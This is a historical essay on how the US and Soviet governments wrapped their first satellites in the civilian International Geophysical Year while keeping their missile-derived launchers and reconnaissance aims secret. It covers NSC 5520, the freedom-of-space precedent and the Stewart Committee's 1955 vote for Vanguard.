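# Satellites, rockets and military secrecy in the International Geophysical Year

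## The Geophysical Year, its satellites and the rockets beneath them

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a programme of coordinated observations of the Earth, its atmosphere and the Sun. Scientists in 67 countries carried it out over the eighteen months from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. NASA's *65 Years Ago* counts eleven sciences in it, from earthquakes and glaciers to the aurora and cosmic rays. The programme also included the first artificial satellites. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957, and the United States followed with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. Both governments presented their satellites as contributions to civilian science, but they launched them on rockets that came out of weapons programmes and kept much about them secret for decades.

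### Scientists' committees and states' money

The idea for the International Geophysical Year came up on 5 April 1950, at a dinner in the Maryland house of the physicist James Van Allen. Lloyd Berkner, an American radio scientist who had run the staff of the Pentagon's research board, wanted a third International Polar Year, after those of 1882–83 and 1932–33. The British geophysicist Sydney Chapman pointed out that solar activity would peak in 1957–58, which settled the date, according to *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year* (Korsmo, 2007). The proposal went through the scientific unions, international associations for single disciplines such as radio science or geodesy, to their federation, the International Council of Scientific Unions. The council widened the plan from the poles to the whole Earth and in 1952 set up a special committee to run it, generally known by its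 French initials, CSAGI. Chapman became its president and Berkner its vice president.

Seats on CSAGI went to disciplines rather than countries, which Korsmo calls a revolution in scientific governance. The rules required a scientific union to nominate any Soviet members, but Bulkeley (2008), in *Aspects of the Soviet IGY*, found from the correspondence that Ivan Bardin, the metallurgist who headed the Soviet IGY committee, simply told CSAGI who the two Soviet "representatives" would be.

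Governments paid for the work. In the United States the National Academy of Sciences appointed a national committee, and in 1954 Congress authorised $13 million for it through the National Science Foundation. The Soviet committee came under the Academy of Sciences and started with a state budget of 13 million roubles, which by 1958 was rising towards about 25 million. Of the 2,456 fixed stations in the IGY's own count, the United States ran 558, the Soviet Union 223 and Britain 129. CSAGI could ask a country to make a measurement and share it, but could not make a defence ministry release anything.

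### Research on military rockets

This hardly mattered for most of the IGY's sciences, since researchers such as glaciologists could work without military support. But direct measurements of the upper atmosphere required a large rocket, and after 1945 only the armed services could procure one.

The American work began with captured German V-2s, the missiles that had fallen on London. At White Sands in New Mexico, the US Army replaced the explosive in their warheads with instruments and ballast, and invited universities and other government agencies to supply the instruments. NASA's *Vanguard*, an official history of the first American satellite project, describes a June 1946 flight that carried a cosmic-ray detector, pressure and temperature gauges, a spectrograph and radio transmitters to an altitude of 67 miles. Over five years, the teams gathered results from forty successful V-2 flights.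 After each flight, a volunteer panel of scientists from universities and military laboratories met to review the findings.

The supply of V-2s was bound to run out, so the Navy paid for two replacements. The Aerobee was small and cheap and became the workhorse. The Viking, which the Naval Research Laboratory ordered from the Glenn L. Martin Company, was larger and could steer, and in May 1954 one reached 158 miles. Both were sounding rockets, which go up, take readings for a few minutes and fall back. They were research vehicles, but the military was also interested in using them for weapons development. In July 1954 the Air Force asked the same laboratory whether an improved Viking could serve as a test vehicle for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the rockets meant to carry nuclear warheads between continents.

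Soviet practice was similar. The R-1 missile was a copy of the V-2. Drew Ex Machina's *Sputnik The Launch of the Space Age* notes that Soviet designers adapted some of their early missiles to lift scientific payloads. Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* presents these flights as cheap, unobtrusive work that the political leadership ignored.

### The Rome resolution

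A satellite would give weeks of data over much of the globe, compared with a few minutes over one spot from a sounding rocket. American engineers had known since the end of the war that a satellite was possible in principle. A Navy committee recommended a research satellite in October 1945. Project Rand, a study group working for the Army Air Forces, did the same in 1946 and thought it could be done in five years, but the Pentagon paid only for studies.

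Homer Newell of the Naval Research Laboratory, who took part in these events, recalls in *The Academy of Sciences Stakes a Claim* that the people who had studied satellites most closely could not discuss them because their studies were classified. S. Fred Singer, a physicist under no such restriction, made some fairly simple calculations and in August 1953 proposed a 45-kilogram research satellite to a congress in Zurich. His estimates were somewhat too optimistic and his method was not the best available, but the people who knew this could not tell him. His campaign still worked, and in September 1954 the unions for radio science and for geodesy and geophysics both passed resolutions in favour of satellites.

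CSAGI met in Rome at the end of that month. On the eve of the meeting, Berkner called ten colleagues to his hotel room, where they argued for six hours. They debated whether such a small satellite could carry enough reliable instruments to justify its cost, and whether it would take support away from sounding rockets, which can measure the atmosphere layer by layer as a satellite cannot. Newell worried that batteries might bubble in weightlessness, and Athelstan Spilhaus, a dean at the University of Minnesota, banged his fist and shouted that they would get batteries that didn't. Berkner and Spilhaus also spoke of the prestige the first nation to launch would gain, so national rivalry was part of the scientists' own case before any government had taken it up. The group agreed unanimously to go ahead.

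On 4 October 1954 CSAGI adopted a text recommending "that thought be given to the launching of small satellite vehicles" and to their instruments, power supply and radio equipment. Its only reference to the launcher is the phrase "the advanced state of present rocket techniques". It does not specify whose rockets these were or who might look at them.

According to Bulkeley, who worked from Russian archives, the Soviet delegates in Rome attended only the closing session, on 4 October, and had no instructions about satellites. They had no accreditation when the meeting opened and had gone to look at volcanoes in southern Italy, returning on the evening of 3 October. Many accounts, including those of Siddiqi and Korsmo, instead have them sitting silently through the satellite discussion, which suggests they had something to hide. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet long-range missiles,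 had in fact sent his government a satellite proposal that May, but the delegates' silence is poor evidence of it.

### Launchers, orbits, tracking and telemetry

A satellite is an object in free fall. The rocket that carries it, called the launcher, lifts it above nearly all the air and gives it enough sideways speed that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as fast as it falls. For a circular orbit, this speed is v = √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and r is the distance from the Earth's centre. A few hundred kilometres up, it is nearly 8 kilometres per second.

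The warhead of an ICBM also falls freely for most of its flight, but it moves more slowly than a satellite and so comes back to the ground some thousands of kilometres away. In 1948 Louis Ridenour of Project Rand gave the initial speed needed as 4.4 miles per second for a missile and 5.4 for a satellite. The satellite needs about 23% more speed and, since energy grows with the square of speed, about 50% more energy per kilogram. A rocket that can carry a heavy warhead across an ocean can therefore put a much lighter load into orbit. Ridenour offered this as a reason to pay for satellites, because the work would also apply to missiles.

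In the Soviet case, the work carried over in the other direction, from missile to satellite launcher. Siddiqi lists the few changes that engineers made to the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM, so that it could launch Sputnik. They removed a 300-kilogram radio package and a system for measuring vibration, changed how long the main engines burned, added a device to push the satellite clear, and replaced the warhead with a new nose. The rocket weighed about 273 tonnes at lift-off and the satellite 83.6 kilograms. The original, heavier satellite design was called Object D because Objects A, B, V and G, named after the preceding letters of the Russian alphabet, were containers for nuclear warheads.

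A satellite, unlike a warhead, does not have to survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere or come down near a target. Three American rocket specialists concluded in early 1955 that reaching orbit required less precise guidance than several existing missile projects did. Their report is attached to the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year's *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955).

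A few numbers, called orbital elements, describe an orbit, and anyone who has them can predict where the satellite will be. Sputnik 1's altitude ranged from 228 to 947 kilometres, its path was tilted about 65 degrees to the equator, and it circled the Earth in a little over 96 minutes. The time for one circuit is T = 2π√(a³/GM), where a is half the long axis of the orbit, so an observer who times successive passes can work out roughly how large the orbit is.

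Tracking means measuring a satellite's position from the ground by radio, eye or camera, and it doesn't require the owner's permission. On the night of Sputnik's launch, Newell and a few colleagues in Washington plotted reported radio sightings on an office map, and within hours they had a fair idea of the orbit.

Telemetry is the stream of instrument readings that a rocket or satellite sends down by radio. According to The Space Review, Sputnik's controllers relied on telemetry from the rocket to learn exactly when its main engine cut off. Anyone under the flight path with a suitable receiver can record the signal. But converting it into temperatures or particle counts requires knowing which part of the signal belongs to which instrument and how each instrument was calibrated.

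### Five parts, and three ways to treat them

A government that launches a satellite can decide separately about five things:

- the purpose, or why it is paying for the satellite at all;
- the launcher, including its power, its guidance and the base it flies from;
- the orbit, including the radio frequencies that others need for tracking;
- the instrument data, along with the key that makes the telemetry readable;
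- the names of the people and institutes that built it.

In May 1955 the American committee was already treating the satellite and its rocket differently on secrecy. The U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year minutes record that the rocket, its fuel and the launching system would "probably involve unavoidable security problems". In the same paragraph, the committee insisted that other nations should be free to inspect the satellite and track it in flight. The committee saw no contradiction between these positions, and in engineering terms there was none. The orbit is the hardest part to keep secret, because the satellite passes over other countries, reflecting sunlight and often transmitting.

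Each part can be open, classified, or covered by a false or partial purpose. A part is open when outsiders can get accurate details, either because the government publishes them or because it helps others measure them. It is classified when the government withholds the details. Outsiders often still know that something is being withheld. In 1957, for example, observers could tell that a very large rocket had launched Sputnik and that the Soviet government was not describing it.

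Cover gives outsiders an explanation instead of leaving a gap. The explanation may be false, or it may be true but incomplete, which is harder to detect because everything an outsider checks will be correct. The public explanation for the American satellite was incomplete. Geophysicists wanted the satellite for the reasons they gave, but NSC 5520, the secret policy paper that approved it in May 1955, added reasons that the public announcement left out.

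Cover of this kind can mislead colleagues as well as adversaries. Berkner had advised the State Department on top-secret psychological warfare. Korsmo reports that when a biography drew on the declassified papers in 2000, more than one IGY veteran admitted to having had no idea what Berkner had been doing. Unlike a physicist whose data are classified, who knows what is missing, a scientist told only half of a project's purpose may not know there is anything to ask about.

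For each IGY satellite, we need to ask which of its five parts the government made public, which it classified and which it hid behind a cover story, and what the scientists who had been promised a shared programme lost as a result.

The main events, with most of the Soviet dates from Siddiqi, fall in this order:

- 4 October 1954: CSAGI, meeting in Rome, recommends that countries consider launching satellites.
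- May 1955: NSC 5520 approves an American scientific satellite, in secret.
- 29 July 1955: the White House announces that the United States will launch satellites during the IGY.
- 2 August 1955: Leonid Sedov, a Soviet academician, tells reporters in Copenhagen that his country expects to launch one too.
- 30 January 1956: the Soviet Council of Ministers approves Object D.
- 11 September 1956: Bardin tells CSAGI in Barcelona that the Soviet IGY programme will include satellites.
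- 1 July 1957: the IGY begins.
- 21 August 1957: the R-7 makes its first successful flight.
- 4 October 1957: Sputnik 1 reaches orbit.
- 6 December 1957: the first American attempt, with a Vanguard rocket, fails on the launch pad.
- 31 January 1958: Explorer 1 reaches orbit on an Army Jupiter C rocket.
- 1 October 1958: the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency, opens.
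- Late 1958: the International Council of Scientific Unions creates the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), and the IGY ends on 31 December.

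## Freedom of space and the scientific satellite as a precedent

NSC 5520 added other purposes to the geophysicists' own, including a legal one. In 1955 no satellite had been launched, and governments had never agreed whether one would need permission to pass over their territory. American officials wanted satellites to be free to pass without permission, because the Air Force was planning to use them to photograph the Soviet Union. They hoped that launching a small scientific satellite first would settle the question before anyone had a strong reason to object.

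### Airspace, orbits and consent

The law was clear enough for aircraft. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs civil aviation, recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". A foreign military aircraft therefore needs permission to enter. The Soviet Union did not join the convention until 1970, but it claimed the same right over its own airspace.

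The convention sets no upper limit to airspace. A lawyer could argue that airspace extends up indefinitely, or that it ends where the air becomes too thin to hold anything up. The convention's annexes gave some support to the second reading, because they define an aircraft as a machine held up by the reactions of the air, which includes balloons but not satellites.

This gap mattered because a satellite cannot steer around a country. The plane of its orbit passes through the centre of the Earth while the Earth turns underneath, so on a 90-minute orbit each pass crosses the equator more than 22 degrees west of the last. Over enough passes, a satellite whose orbit is tilted 65 degrees to the equator passes over every country between 65 degrees north and 65 degrees south. If all those countries had to agree beforehand, any one could stop the launch.

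Freedom of space meant that a satellite could pass over a country without its permission. Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* describes how Eisenhower's closest advisers settled on the idea in the spring of 1955, using the law of the high seas as their model. A ship outside territorial waters may sail past a foreign coast without anyone's consent, and its crew may look at the coast through a telescope.

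Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which he made at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, required Soviet agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other facilities for aerial photography and supervise the flights together. Soviet leaders privately refused the same day, calling the plan an attempt to collect target information. Eisenhower later said he had known they would. American flights over Soviet territory therefore remained illegal, but the refusal did not affect freedom of space, which did not require Soviet agreement.

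### Why reconnaissance satellites needed the principle

Eisenhower worried above all about a surprise nuclear attack by the Soviet Union, and his government knew very little about the country. In the early 1950s, American intelligence officers were still searching captured German files for aerial photographs of it taken about a decade earlier. Flights along the border showed defences near the frontier but almost nothing of the interior.

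RAND, which had been Project Rand until it became an independent research corporation in 1948, thought a satellite could fill the gap. In April 1951 its engineers described one that would hold itself steady while a television camera scanned the ground and a transmitter sent down the pictures. Their final report, Project Feed Back, came out on 1 March 1954. It proposed a near-polar orbit whose plane would rotate once a year, in step with the Sun, so that the camera always had good light. The engineers expected 30 million pictures in a year, as many as the Air Force's photographic archive had accumulated over the previous twenty-five years. Hall notes that they did not say how the Air Force would find enough people to examine them.

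The legal difficulty was already apparent in 1952, when the Air Force convened a panel on reconnaissance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, known as the Beacon Hill group. Its members suggested flying cameras on high-altitude aircraft and balloons near Soviet territory, and warned that crossing the border would need approval at the highest political level. They mentioned satellites only briefly, as future vehicles that would inevitably cross the border.

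The Air Force went ahead with planning. It asked for design studies in November 1954 and issued a formal requirement for observation satellites, under the name WS 117L, on 16 March 1955. The satellites would weigh thousands of pounds and be launched on the Atlas, an ICBM still under development. American plans therefore included a reconnaissance satellite before a scientific one. An early official history held by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, dates the country's first space programme of any kind to 1954, when the Air Force received permission to begin this work, about a year before the government approved a scientific satellite.

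In March 1954, Eisenhower asked a group of scientific advisers to study surprise attack. This Technological Capabilities Panel, led by James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported on 14 February 1955. Most of the report concerned missiles and radar, but in the part on intelligence the panel recommended starting work at once on a small scientific satellite that would travel above national airspace and establish freedom of space for later military satellites.

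The panel wanted the precedent set well before any observation satellite flew. Killian regarded RAND's observation satellite as a "peripheral project" and refused to support it until after Sputnik. His colleagues were more interested in the U-2, an aircraft designed to fly above 70,000 feet, out of reach of any known fighter. They left it out of the report because it was so secret.

The geophysicists' proposal reached the government a month later, on 14 March 1955. They had their own reasons for it, going back to the Rome resolution, but it suited the panel's purpose very well.

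### The terms of NSC 5520

Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense for research and development, drafted the policy, *NSC 5520* (1955). The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military affairs, considered it on 26 May 1955. The document has twelve numbered paragraphs, followed by annexes on money, technology and publicity.

The Pentagon believed it could put a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds into orbit in 1957–58 with adapted versions of existing rockets. The project would cost about $20 million, including $10–15 million for the launchers and $2.5 million for tracking. The IGY committee had asked for a satellite closer to 50 pounds. A satellite of 5 or 10 pounds had no room for a reconnaissance camera, but it could still serve as a precedent for freedom of space.

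Paragraph 6 lists the political gains. The first country to launch would win prestige, especially since other governments would see the connection with intercontinental missiles. The satellite would also "provide a test of the principle of 'Freedom of Space'". Officials were still studying what the principle implied, but their preliminary work had found no legal obstacle to a launch. Paragraph 7 addresses the fear that a satellite might serve as a bomber. A bomb released from a satellite would not fall on the country below, because it would be moving at the satellite's speed and would stay in the same orbit.

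The paper then turns to the IGY, which offered "an excellent opportunity" to attach the satellite to a cooperative programme. The Council wanted international auspices in order to emphasise peaceful purposes, but only on four conditions:

- The arrangement had to leave the United States free to act as it wished on satellites and related programmes.
- It must not delay the satellite or the research connected with it.
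- It had to protect classified information, such as the means of launching.
- It must not involve any action that implied a need for prior consent from the nations under the orbit.

The last condition protects the precedent. Asking countries for permission to send a satellite over them would have weakened it, even if they had all said yes, because a government that asks concedes that the other may refuse. Tracking stations abroad would still need their hosts' agreement, however, and American diplomats could seek it as long as they asked only about the station.

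Under paragraph 9, the satellite and much of the information about its orbit would be public, but "the means of launching would be classified". The geophysicists had hoped for more openness, and on 6 May their chairman, Joseph Kaplan, had written to the National Science Foundation that rockets such as the Viking and the Aerobee were commercially available and raised no classification problem. His letter is attached to the 18 May minutes of the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year. By then the committee expected security restrictions on the rocket.

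For many years the public could read only a censored version of NSC 5520, which lacked all of paragraph 5 and parts of paragraphs 2, 8 and 11. The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* reports that a complete copy, released later, justifies the scientific satellite by citing "intelligence purposes". According to Hall, the policy also treated the IGY satellites as technical forerunners of military ones. The Council therefore expected the small satellite to provide engineering experience as well as a legal precedent.

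Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, explained in an annex why the IGY was useful. He expected Soviet propaganda to play on people's fears of an object overhead, so he wanted a sponsor that was hard to criticise and "many voices speaking for numbers of nations" to reassure the public. He also noted that the Soviet Union belonged to the body that had endorsed satellites at Rome. If the Soviet Union called the American satellite a threat, the United States could point to that endorsement. He added that the knowledge shared with the world would, of course, not include the method of launching.

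### The announcement and the CIA's part

Eisenhower approved the policy on 27 May, after considering it overnight. On 27 July, he met Quarles, the director of the National Science Foundation and the under-secretary of state to decide how to announce the programme. They agreed to present it as a contribution to science throughout the world and to avoid linking it to missile development. According to NASA's *Statement by James C. Hagerty, The White House, July 29, 1955*, officials briefed reporters orally on 28 July and dated the written statement the following day. The National Science Foundation would direct the project, and the Department of Defense would supply "logistic and technical support". The statement did not mention freedom of space.

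Eisenhower had given his Open Skies speech in Geneva eight days before this announcement, asking for permission to observe the Soviet Union from the air. The satellite his staff announced in Washington would not need any country's permission to pass overhead.

The secrecy also kept parts of the government uninformed. In 1956 the administration told officials not to discuss spaceflight in public, to avoid an international argument about overflight. Bernard Schriever, the Air Force general in charge of missiles and satellites, gave a speech about space in February 1957 and was ordered the next day to stop using the word. He was still angry in 1985, when he called the IGY satellite "kind of a scientific boondoggle". Hall finds that Schriever and other commanders had never learned of the Council's deliberations and so did not understand the restriction.

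Some senior civilian scientists apparently knew more than these generals. After the Council discussed Sputnik on 10 October 1957, its secretary sent a memorandum to everyone who held a copy of NSC 5520, with copies to the director of the National Science Foundation and the president of the National Academy of Sciences, who had both attended the meeting. The two men had probably read the policy, including the sentence about testing freedom of space, while most of the researchers building instruments for the satellite probably had not.

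The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was also involved in the programme, through Richard Bissell, an economist who had joined the agency in early 1954 as an assistant to its director and later managed the U-2. The Space Review credits him with inventing the idea of freedom of space and calls the documentary evidence definitive, though perhaps incomplete. Two of the documents it describes show a narrower role. One assigned Bissell to monitor the satellite policy from the spring of 1955. Another recorded that he directed several million dollars of CIA money to Vanguard, the Navy project that the Pentagon had chosen to launch the satellite, when it ran far over budget. Frederick Durant, a former CIA space analyst, suggested that Bissell did this to gain a say in the project.

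Neither document shows who thought of the principle. RAND had studied the political effects of satellites since 1949 and devoted a paper to them in October 1950, so Bissell had predecessors to draw on. The CIA's money is better evidence of how seriously it took the programme. The estimated cost of the six planned satellites had risen from $20 million to $100 million by May 1957, when the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, complained that satellites had too many promoters and no bankers. The CIA's few million dollars would not have saved the project, but an intelligence agency had little reason to spend them on geophysics alone.

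### From a harmless satellite to a spy satellite

The plan depended on a chain of reasoning that NSC 5520 never sets out in full. It can be put in four steps:

1. A small scientific satellite passes over many countries and does them no harm.
2. Their governments do not protest.
3. Because nobody protests, the passage of satellites comes to count as lawful.
4. What is lawful for one satellite is lawful for all, including one with a camera.

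The first step posed little physical danger. According to an annex to NSC 5520, the rocket's heavy first stage would drop into the sea and the satellite would mostly vaporise on re-entry. But the orbit considered in the annex weakened the test. A launch from Florida into that orbit would take the satellite no further north than 35 degrees, just short of the southernmost point of the Soviet Union. The satellite would have passed over India, Brazil and much of Africa, but never over the Soviet Union, whose lack of objection mattered most. The geophysicists' original plan, an orbit around the equator, would have kept it even further away.

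The same annex warns that an inclined orbit might require substantially more diplomatic negotiation. This is in tension with the Council's condition that nobody should have to give consent, and the drafters seem not to have reconciled the two.

Whether governments would stay silent was much less certain, as the Air Force found out in early 1956. In a project called Genetrix, it released 516 large balloons from Western Europe over four weeks to drift across the Soviet Union with automatic cameras. The Air Force described them as weather research, but the Soviet government protested strongly and displayed captured balloons and equipment to the press in Moscow. Eisenhower cancelled the project on 6 February. Only 67 balloons reached the recovery area near Japan and Alaska, and aircraft and ships recovered the cameras from 44 of them. The Air Force later tried a few balloons that flew higher,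 and Eisenhower stopped those too.

Genetrix is a warning about the second step, because a scientific explanation did not prevent a protest, but the comparison is imperfect. The balloons flew through air that plainly belonged to the country below, under a rule the United States had signed. Many also came down with their cameras, which Soviet officials could display as evidence that the weather story was false. A satellite would fly far above any aircraft, nobody could bring it down, and it would burn up if it fell. Unlike the balloons, the IGY satellite also carried an honest scientific payload that outsiders could examine.

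The Soviet Union performed the test itself. Sputnik 1 crossed the United States and nearly every other inhabited country, and the Soviet government had not asked any of them for permission. On 8 October 1957 Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn by establishing freedom of international space. He repeated the point to the National Security Council two days later and added that no country had so far protested. The Soviet satellite suited his purpose better than the American one would have, because the government most likely to complain about American overflights had now made overflights of its own.

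Washington does not appear to have let Moscow go first on purpose. In the papers of 1955, Rockefeller called the contest "a race that we cannot afford to lose". But officials accepted some risk of losing to keep the first American satellite scientific. In November 1956 Quarles forbade the Air Force to build even a mock-up of its reconnaissance satellite without his personal permission, and Hall reports that the service learned that under no circumstances would a military satellite go up before a scientific one. That restriction lasted almost a year. Even after Sputnik, Eisenhower told the Council that the existing programme was well reasoned and that the country should adhere to it.

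The third step, from silence to law, needed more than Quarles suggested. International lawyers do not usually hold that silence alone creates a rule. A custom becomes binding when states follow a practice and accept that they are following a rule. A government that said nothing in 1957 might have accepted the passage of all satellites, or it might equally have accepted only those in a scientific programme that both launching countries had announced beforehand and that would end in December 1958.

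In 1959, a United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space leaned cautiously towards the wider interpretation. It observed that during the IGY countries had acted as if satellites could fly over any territory, and it thought that through this practice they might have begun to recognise a general rule that outer space was free for everyone to use. This was close to the outcome hoped for in NSC 5520. However, the committee's mandate covered only peaceful uses, and the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

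The IGY satellites had made freedom of space seem normal, but it took a decade of negotiation to turn it into firm law. The UN General Assembly endorsed the principle in December 1961 and again, in a fuller declaration, in December 1963. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made it binding on the states that joined. Article I makes outer space free for exploration and use by all states, and Article II bars national claims of sovereignty there. The treaty still does not specify the height at which airspace ends.

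American officials cared most about the fourth step, and they did not act as if Sputnik had settled it. In July 1958 the Department of Defense asked for approval, for planning purposes only, of a reconnaissance programme that included eight test satellites. The State Department's *Briefing Note for the 374th NSC Meeting* stresses that the satellites would orbit over the USSR, and shows that Killian, now the president's science adviser, wanted to modify the recommendation. The Council would hardly have needed to consider their path if a right to pass had automatically covered every satellite.

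Soviet diplomats accepted that satellites could pass overhead, but in 1962 they proposed a UN declaration that using them to gather intelligence over foreign territory was incompatible with the aims of exploring space. The American government took the threat seriously. According to a history held by the NRO, the president asked senior officials for a policy that would keep the United States free to operate reconnaissance satellites and prevent political and physical interference with them. He approved their recommendations on 10 July 1962.

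The Soviet Union dropped its objection to reconnaissance satellites in the autumn of 1963. By then it had been flying photographic satellites of its own for more than a year, and a ban would have applied to them too. The Soviet Union's interest in keeping its own satellites probably did more to protect American ones than anything the IGY had established. The IGY precedent still mattered, because it had narrowed the argument. In 1962 Soviet diplomats could no longer say that a satellite overhead was trespassing, as their government had said of the balloons and of the U-2 that Soviet forces shot down in May 1960. They had to argue that photographing the ground from a lawful orbit was wrong, which was harder because their own country was doing it.

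The 1967 treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but does not mention cameras, so reconnaissance satellites gained legal protection without their owners having to admit that they existed. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials disagreed about whether this secrecy was wise. Some argued that more openness would make space reconnaissance legitimate by removing the stigma of espionage, while others feared how the rest of the world would react. President Carter publicly acknowledged the photographic satellites in October 1978, twenty-three years after the White House announced the scientific satellite.

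## What counted as a civilian satellite

When the White House announced a scientific satellite in July 1955, the government had not yet chosen a rocket to launch it. All three proposals came from the armed services. Officials could still call the project civilian, but the word might describe the satellite's purpose, its instruments, its rocket, its managers or the agency that paid for it. Each proposal was civilian in only some of these respects.

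### The Army, Navy and Air Force plans

Quarles, who had drafted NSC 5520, asked a panel of eight advisers to compare the plans. Historians call the panel the Stewart Committee, after its chairman, Homer Stewart. NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan* reconstructs its work from the committee's report and its members' later accounts.

The Army's plan, Orbiter, came from Wernher von Braun, who had worked on the V-2 in wartime Germany and now led the Army's missile designers at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. He wanted to put three stages of small solid-fuel rockets on top of a Redstone missile, which was already in flight tests, and launch a satellite of only 5 pounds. The Navy's Office of Naval Research had also contributed $88,000 to Orbiter, according to Time's *Reach for the Stars*.

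The Naval Research Laboratory proposed launching a satellite of about 40 pounds on a new three-stage rocket. The first stage would be a modified Viking, and in the version the committee came to prefer, the second would be an improved Aerobee. The written proposal was vague about much of the rest, and did not explain how the upper stages would spin and fire or how the satellite would separate from the last of them.

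The Air Force put forward its Atlas ICBM, but only in case the committee rejected both other plans.

| | Orbiter | Naval Research Laboratory | Air Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite | 5 pounds | about 40 pounds | 150 pounds |
| First stage | Redstone, an Army missile | Viking, a sounding rocket, modified | Atlas, an ICBM under development |
| Estimated cost | $17.7 million | none at first | $16.35 million |

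The estimates were little better than guesses. In mid-August the laboratory put its own total at $12 million by one account and $20 million by another, then raised it to $28.8 million on 8 September.

### Testing the plans

All three plans promised results for the IGY, so purpose did not distinguish them. Nor was the purpose ever purely scientific. NSC 5520 had secret aims, and the Navy's preliminary agreement with the Glenn L. Martin Company, which would build the rocket, called for a satellite that "will enhance the prestige of the United States".

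The laboratory was well ahead on payload. It had designed a 34-pound package, including 10 pounds of scientific instruments, 12 pounds of batteries and a 2-pound radio tracking device called Minitrack. One proposed experiment would measure ultraviolet light from hydrogen in space. Another would use a magnetometer to look for an electric current circling the Earth above the ionosphere. Orbiter's 5 pounds left little room for such experiments.

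The Viking was a research rocket and the Redstone was a weapon, which also made the laboratory's launcher look more civilian, but the difference was smaller than it seemed. According to the notes to NASA's account, the laboratory had worked out both versions of its satellite rocket in 1954, while studying for the Air Force how a missile re-enters the atmosphere. For the third-stage motor, its engineers went to Thiokol, which was developing one under an Army contract at Redstone Arsenal. At a meeting on 31 August 1955, the Navy and Martin agreed on little except that they would meet again, who would supply the satellite, and that most parts of the rocket would be classified "Confidential".

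The military managed the project. In July the White House had put the National Science Foundation in charge, but the Pentagon's directive of 9 September, quoted in NASA's *Getting the Launch Program Started*, told the Navy to "manage the technical program" under policy guidance from Quarles's office. The directive also required the services to submit anything meant for publication to a security review. A civilian scientist, John Hagen, headed the project, which was soon named Vanguard. He ran the laboratory's astronomy division, and most of his senior staff were civilian researchers. But they worked under a Navy captain, the Office of Naval Research, the secretary of the Navy and the Department of Defense.

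Who should pay remained unsettled for two years. Under the September directive, the Navy was to advance the money until someone found "other sources". When officials met soon afterwards to discuss what the National Science Foundation (NSF) might contribute, an admiral replied, "NSF is out," and one of Quarles's staff corrected him. By the spring of 1957 the cost estimate had risen several times over, and neither the Pentagon nor the NSF wanted to pay. According to the National Security Council (1957) minutes of 10 May, Alan Waterman, the NSF's director, thought the Pentagon had the clearer obligation to ask Congress for more. Later in the meeting Wilson, the defense secretary, called Vanguard pure research, because the United States had promised its results to the whole world. He thought his department therefore could not properly pay for it. Eisenhower told them to go to Congress together,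 but the new money was to go to the Pentagon.

Vanguard had a scientific payload and a launcher derived partly from scientific rockets, but the military managed and funded the project. The other proposals the Stewart Committee considered were also military projects.

### The vote of 3 August 1955

The committee dropped Atlas early. The version it needed would not fly before January 1958, and the Air Force officer who presented the plan admitted that a satellite would compete with the ICBM for facilities, engines and skilled staff.

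To compare the other two, the members considered nine factors:

- the smallest payload and lowest altitude that would still be useful;
- how long the satellite would stay in orbit;
- tracking;
- the potential to grow into more advanced scientific and military devices;
- use of existing facilities and skills;
- minimum delay to military projects;
- scientific value;
- "broad national interest";
- economy over five years.

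According to NASA, the members took "broad national interest" to mean a successful launch that did not disturb the missile programmes or cost more than Congress would accept. That reading left out diplomatic concerns such as overflight. It also left out whether the satellite looked civilian, which is not on the list as a separate criterion either.

The hardest argument was about engine margin, the performance a rocket has to spare when something falls short. The Redstone's engine gave 75,000 pounds of thrust and the Viking's less than 30,000, but the laboratory's supporters claimed that the Viking had the better margin because the Redstone was so heavy. George Clement, a committee member, went to Alabama on 28 July and came back thinking that the Redstone would probably be unsatisfactory even if the Army stripped it down. His side also distrusted Orbiter's clusters of small rockets, in which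 many motors had to work together.

The laboratory's plan also had an advantage in guidance. A rocket must release its satellite moving almost parallel to the ground. If the angle is wrong, the orbit dips on one side, and a low orbit may dip into air thick enough to bring the satellite down. At 200 miles the laboratory could tolerate an error of only 0.67 degrees, but at 300 miles it could tolerate 2 degrees and use simpler, more reliable equipment. The Aerobee stage would get the satellite to 300 miles but would take six months longer to develop than an all-solid upper section.

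Stewart and another member, Clifford Furnas, disagreed with the majority. They thought the Redstone had more power and fewer problems left to solve, and that the Viking plan worked only with margins "at the limit of current engineering knowledge". No one had tested the improved fuel planned for the second stage, and the maker of the third stage had tried its fuel only in small motors. With the IGY ending in December 1958, Stewart wanted to use equipment that was already partly developed. The majority replied that Orbiter also had uncertainties over fuel and spin.

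Everyone agreed that the Navy's tracking and instruments were better. Orbiter's designers at first relied on optical tracking alone and added radio only in the July version, with the laboratory's own transmitter as one option. Furnas later wrote that the committee would have liked to combine the Army's rocket with the Navy's instruments, but that no service would give people, money or sometimes even information to a project that another service would get the credit for.

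On 3 August three members voted for the laboratory and two, Stewart and Furnas, for Orbiter. The other two said they were not missile experts and joined the majority, making the vote five to two. The eighth member, Robert McMath, a University of Michigan astronomer, was ill. According to a rumour printed in 1961, he later said he would have voted for Orbiter. That would have tied the vote at three to three, and the two non-specialists might then have chosen Orbiter too.

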